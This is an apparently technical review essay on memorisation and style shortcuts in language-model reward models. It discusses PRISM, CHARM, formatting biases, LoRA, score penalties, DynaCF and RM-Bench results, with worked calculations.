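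Later turns in PRISM, which supply up to a third of all pairs, complicate the result because the same model writes both responses. Verhoeven and colleagues find that performance drops on these pairs, particularly for TM. The reward models may struggle when they can't rely on a difference in writing style.

However, the pairs in which the same model wrote both responses are almost exactly the pairs from later turns, and later turns differ in other ways. The two responses are probably more similar, which makes it harder for training to separate their scores. The prompt also includes the conversation so far.

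Later turns also lack companion pairs. In the earlier calculation with four ranked responses, one step of training on all six pairs widened their gaps by 1.67 units on average, compared with 1 unit for one step on an isolated pair. TM would therefore be lower on later turns even if the identity of the writing model had no effect on the reward model's scores.

The regression does not include turn number as a feature, so it may attribute part of that number's effect to the writing model. Popular models are also overrepresented in later turns, because only first-turn winners continue to those turns. Repeating the regression on first turns alone would remove both problems.

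### When the writer stands for quality

The identity of the writing model is useful evidence if one model gives better answers. It becomes a shortcut when the reward model gives a model's style more credit than its answers deserve. Kendall's tau can't distinguish these cases because it compares only the order of the models. If users prefer A to B 55% of the time and a reward model favours A 95% of the time, the rankings still agree perfectly.

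Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, measured the size of the preference as well. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, which summarise people's votes on each model. If one model is rated E₁ and another E₂, people should prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model further trained on preferences, was rated 1216 and GPT-4o mini 1273, so people should prefer Gemma's response about 42% of the time. From the mismatch that Zhu and colleagues report, the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward appears to have given Gemma a win rate of about 79%. Three of the four other reward models they tested overvalued Gemma nearly as much.

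All five reward models still gave higher average scores to models with higher Elo ratings. Reward models can therefore rank writing models roughly correctly overall while badly overvaluing a few of them. The most overvalued models had all been trained on preferences. When Zhu and colleagues scored the responses of 228 language models, many of the 60 with the highest scores were small, preference-trained models. This training may well have taught them to produce the features that reward models score highly.

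Elo ratings reflect Arena voters' tastes in length and formatting as well as response quality, and the voters' questions may differ from those behind the responses that the reward models scored. But the gap between 42% and 79% is probably too large for these differences to explain all of it.

PRISM doesn't test whether reward models generalise to unfamiliar writing models, because every reward model trained on responses from the same 21. Holding out a fifth of the users doesn't hold out any of the writing models, so a rule such as "responses in this model's style usually win" works just as well on the held-out users. TG on PRISM therefore fully counts correct rankings that come from recognising a familiar style. Researchers could instead leave every response by one writing model out of training, then measure how well reward models rank its responses. If TG for those pairs falls sharply, the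 reward models trained with its responses were relying on its style.

### Formatting

Formatting may account for part of the writer's effect on PRISM. The regression's 84 text features don't include bold text, bullet points or emojis, which some language models use more often than others.

In Zhu and colleagues' data, Skywork-Reward initially tended to score responses with emojis higher. Emojis appeared in 357 of the higher-scored responses and 150 of the lower-scored ones, a ratio of 2.38. The researchers then subtracted a constant from all of Gemma's scores to align its win rate with the Elo ratings. This reduced the ratio to 0.61 for emojis and from 1.24 to 0.87 for bold text, but barely changed it for length. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias towards Gemma comes from patterns in its writing.

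That may be true, but the change in the ratios is weak evidence for it. If Gemma had written every response that contained an emoji, a fall in its win rate from 79% to 42% would lower the ratio from about 3.8 to 0.7, regardless of how the reward model scored emojis.

Tests on matched pairs are more informative because the two responses differ only in formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made copies of responses with one kind of formatting removed, then tested several preference models on 200 pairs for each kind. FsfairX, one of the reward models that overvalued Gemma, scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs, but the version with emojis higher in only 15%. So bold text might explain why it overvalued Gemma, but emojis can't.

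These percentages measure how consistent a preference is but indicate little about its strength. A reward model that gave bold text a bonus of just 0.1 points would prefer it in all 200 pairs, because the responses in each pair differ only in the bold text. In ordinary pairs, where the content also differs, the same bonus would rarely change the ranking.

A reward model needs few examples to learn such a rule. The researchers removed responses with lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, then added a small number of matched pairs in which the list version was preferred. Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the list version 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs (0.14% of the dataset) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. The test pairs were new, so the model had learned a general preference for lists.

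CM would be low for the 100 pairs in this experiment. If one were left out of training, the model would still learn to prefer lists from the other 99, so TG for the missing pair would stay high. A small batch of unusual pairs can therefore introduce a shortcut without any of those pairs looking memorised. The memorised pairs would be elsewhere in the data, among those in which someone preferred plain prose to a list.

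### Testing causes by rewriting responses

Matched pairs can test only the features that researchers think of and can edit cleanly. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose explanations for a reward model's choices and tested each proposal by rewriting the responses. To test the explanation "gives a concrete example", the researchers add an example to the lower-scoring response and remove the one in the higher-scoring response. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

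Plausible explanations often failed. For FsfairX, only 36% of the explanations proposed by GPT-4o passed both tests, and the best of the specially trained models reached 48%. The features in the PRISM regression haven't been tested this way.

Rewriting a response to add a behaviour usually makes it longer, and removing one makes it shorter. If a reward model favours long responses, almost any behaviour that takes a sentence to express could therefore pass both tests. A fair test of the PRISM results would change compliance or framing while keeping length fixed, and separately change length while keeping everything else fixed. Researchers could then compare how much each edit changes the scores given by reward models trained on the pair and by those that weren't.

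## How training choices change what is memorised

A pair's position on the memorisation map can change even if its text and label stay the same, because TM and TG are averages over reward models trained in one particular way. Models that rank a pair wrongly after one pass through the data may have firmly memorised the preference after three. A training method that weakens a shortcut may let models rank the same pair correctly without training on it.

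### One pass or three

Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models for three epochs, although validation accuracy peaked after the first and then fell by two points on PRISM and three on Community Alignment. They did this deliberately, following Dankers and colleagues, who had also trained well past convergence to study memorisation. The maps therefore describe models trained for longer than the usual single epoch, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used in its early experiments.

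In *Command A* (2025), its report on the language model of that name, Cohere says that its reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere therefore trained them in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples relabelled by other reward models, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that training for more than one epoch can help. The teams used different data, models and settings, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

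The training curves from PRISM show that memorisation starts early. The loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch. If the model had learned only general rules in the first epoch, the loss would have kept falling smoothly into the second. The drop means that one pass was enough for the model to store something about particular pairs, or about other pairs from the same users.

Verhoeven and colleagues continued five of the runs for ten epochs, saw the same pattern, and concluded that the model had memorised all the data. That conclusion is too strong, because the curve shows only the average loss, and the model can fit many pairs without memorising them.

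Before reward training, Verhoeven and colleagues also trained the language model for one epoch to write the chosen responses, so the reward models had already been trained on one response from each pair. If this stage used only the training users' responses, a reward model could learn to score familiar text higher. This rule would work on many training pairs and fail on held-out ones, which would raise CM. It would work especially well on Community Alignment, where the winning response in a turn never appears as the loser in another pair from that turn. Running this stage on unrelated text instead would show whether the earlier exposure affects CM.

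### How a pair changes sides

Two invented pairs show how the number of passes can change which preferences look memorised. In the first, a user chooses between two poems in very different styles, and models that haven't trained on the pair score them equally. In the second, a user prefers the shorter of two similar cover letters, but models that haven't trained on the pair score the longer one 1.5 points higher. Suppose each pass widens a pair's gap by k(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. The model's internal states for the two letters are half as far apart as those for the two poems, so k is a quarter as large for the letters (1 instead of 4).

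| Passes | Poems: TM | Poems: CM | Letters: TM | Letters: CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

After one pass, the poems look much more memorised than the letters. After three passes they look equally memorised, and after ten the letters look more memorised. As training continues, TM approaches 1 for every pair whose label the model can fit, so CM approaches 1 − TG. Factors that affect how fast a model learns a pair therefore matter most early in training, and factors that affect how it ranks the pair before training on it matter more later.

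On PRISM, the user margin mainly predicts TM. If this is because models learn strong preferences faster, the link between user margin and CM should be present after one epoch and fade in very long runs. The effect of violating a shortcut should grow with more epochs. But the table holds TG fixed, and TG also changes in real training. If the bias towards longer letters grew from 1.5 to 3 points, TG would fall from 0.18 to 0.05, and CM could rise even if the model stored the pair no better.

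Testing this would take little extra compute, because researchers could save each of the 25 models after its first epoch and calculate TM and TG at that point too. Without this comparison, the rankings of causes in the earlier sections are supported only for models trained for three epochs.

### Larger models

In the repeat of the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, TM was slightly higher than in the original and TG improved little, so CM also rose slightly. The feature blocks kept nearly the same ranking, but their SHAP values were somewhat smaller, which Verhoeven and colleagues attribute to noise from the smaller number of runs.

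Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters from the repeat. A 70-billion-parameter model is 23 times as large as the larger of the two they tested. Larger language models tend both to memorise more, which raises CM, and to generalise better, which lowers it. If a larger model raised a pair's TM from 0.80 to 0.90 and its TG from 0.30 to 0.50, CM would fall from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the model fitted the pair better.

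Both models also came from the same generation of the Llama family, which isolates the effect of size but leaves other starting models untested. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of starting model affects what a reward model does well, even within one family.

### Adapters

Verhoeven and colleagues did not update all the weights of their models. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

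W′ = W + BA.

If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 32, used on PRISM and Community Alignment, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers. Across the whole model, LoRA trained 22.5 million parameters, or 2% of the total.

According to Verhoeven and colleagues, almost all earlier work on language models found that methods such as adapters and LoRA reduce memorisation. In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models trained with adapters memorised less than fully fine-tuned models that predicted validation text equally well. In 2025, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin attributed part of the reduction to the adapter acting as a bottleneck for information. Wang and Li found the same year that models trained with LoRA still memorised some of their data, but much less than fully fine-tuned ones.

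These studies concern language models, which have to store whole passages. A preference takes only one bit, because it records which of two responses won. Each PRISM run trained on about 46,000 pairs, with nearly 490 adapter parameters per pair, so limited capacity probably didn't stop the reward models from storing preferences. The adapter may still have slowed them down or made some pairs harder to fit than others. Verhoeven and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to full training. TM would probably be higher with full training, but different pairs might have the highest CM.

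### Penalising extreme scores

Developers can also change the loss. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces overfitting to how a reward model widens its score gaps. The last layer's weights hardly grow during training, so the model widens the gaps mainly by lengthening the internal state vectors for the responses. The lengths of these vectors become more spread out, and on unfamiliar text both the lengths and the scores vary unpredictably.

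Their remedy is to add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

A batch is the set of pairs used for one update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains extreme scores. It doesn't do this directly, because scores of +10 and −10 average to zero and incur no penalty. The gradient they give in support is for a different penalty, on the average of the squared scores.

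Neither version would prevent a model from memorising a pair. The penalty on the average does not limit the gap between a pair's two scores. The penalty on squared scores, with λ = 0.01, would keep an isolated pair's gap from growing much beyond 3.9, but a gap of 3.9 already gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.98. The PRISM and Community Alignment models also had a loss term to keep scores centred, and they still memorised pairs. Score penalties are therefore more likely to change the split by changing which rules a model learns, and so its TG, than by limiting TM.

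### Reweighting and reordering the pairs

*DynaCF*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), targets shortcuts by giving some pairs less weight. Before training, the researchers use fixed rules to make versions of each chosen response with plainer formatting, wording or tone but the same content. During training, they measure sensitivity, which is how much the gap between the chosen and rejected scores changes when a plainer version replaces the original. If the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.5, and the pair's weight in the loss falls from 1 to 0.5. The weight can't fall below 0.1. They also add a penalty if the plainer version scores below the rejected response.

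Giving less weight to pairs that follow a shortcut should weaken the shortcut. TG would then rise for pairs that violate the shortcut, and their CM would tend to fall.

As defined, though, the extra penalty also applies when the original chosen response already scored below the rejected one. Any wrongly ranked pair that has a plainer version can therefore lose weight, even if formatting made no difference. A model would have to memorise these pairs, which include label errors and sincere minority preferences. Halving the cover-letter pair's usual weight would lower its TM after three passes from 0.62 to 0.41, and its CM from 0.44 to 0.22. The method may thus reduce memorisation for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

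Curriculum learning weights all pairs equally but changes their order, usually from easy to hard. Suppose a model has learned from easy pairs to favour longer responses by 1.5 points. When it reaches a pair in which the shorter response won, the slope of the loss is 0.82, compared with 0.50 at the start of training. The hard pair therefore produces a larger update, and less training follows that could undo it. This should raise TM for hard pairs, so curricula might shift memorisation towards them. Verhoeven and colleagues conjecture that misallocated memorisation may explain recent reports that curricula work well. Cohere's two stages also put the best data last, when a model is most likely to retain individual pairs.

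### Better accuracy on hard pairs

Hong et al. and Liu et al. both tested their methods on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. In its easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the hard ones it has the plainer style, so a model that relies on length or formatting will tend to choose wrongly.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
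|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain loss | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| Llama 8B, score penalty (λ = 0.01) | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 4B, plain loss | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 8B, plain loss | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The score penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons by about eight points but lowered it by nearly as much on easy ones. The model apparently relied less on style without getting better at judging content. DynaCF's gain is more convincing because it improved accuracy on hard comparisons with almost no loss on easy ones.

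The effect of model size is less clear. DynaCF helped the smaller Qwen model more, and Liu and colleagues suggest that small reward models are more prone to shortcuts. But Hong and colleagues found that their penalty helped more as model size increased.

Liu and colleagues also tried calculating the weights once, before training. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was then 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for the plain loss. They conclude that a pair's reliance on surface features depends on what the model has learned so far. Another possible reason for the lower accuracy is that an untrained reward model ranks about half of pairs wrongly, so the extra penalty would have reduced the weights of many pairs more or less at random.

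As in the earlier experiments on hard and easy pairs, better benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether memorisation changed. Suppose a method raises average TG from 0.60 to 0.65. CM falls from 0.20 to 0.15 if TM stays at 0.80, but increases to 0.25 if TM rises to 0.90.

Hong and colleagues offer some evidence about overfitting by estimating how many independent directions a model's internal states effectively occupy. With the plain loss, this number was 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. With the score penalty, it was about 33.5 on both. The penalty evidently changed how the model represents its training data. But the number describes the whole dataset, and a model could store thousands of individual preferences without changing it much.

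A drop in benchmark accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, and Verhoeven and colleagues cite this as evidence that memorised shortcuts inflate evaluations. But Malik and colleagues also made the test harder by requiring models, for most questions, to pick one correct response out of four instead of one out of two. If the comparisons were independent, a model that wins each one 90% of the time would beat three wrong responses 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, a drop of 17 points without any memorisation.

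### DPO and AI feedback

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest studying DPO and reward models trained on AI feedback next. For DPO, researchers could calculate TM and TG from the implied rewards. The results might differ from those of a standard reward model, because DPO can widen the gap between two responses' implied rewards only by changing the probabilities of the words in those responses. A model trained with DPO might therefore memorise the wording of a response along with the preference.

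AI feedback would change the likely causes of memorisation. If a single language model labels every pair, its preferences recur throughout the dataset, and a reward model can learn them as general rules. Pairs labelled according to those preferences would have a high TG and a low CM, however odd the preferences were. The reward model would still have to memorise only the labels that the language model assigned inconsistently. With just one annotator, researchers would have to hold out prompts or the models that wrote the responses, rather than whole annotators.

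Hong and colleagues tested reward models on responses from familiar and unfamiliar models, using another reward model's preferences as the standard instead of human judgments. On new prompts answered by familiar models, the rankings from a reward model trained with the plain loss had a Kendall's tau of 0.705 with that standard. Tau fell to 0.587 when unfamiliar models wrote the responses. Reward models can therefore depend on familiar writing styles even without disagreement or mistakes by human annotators.
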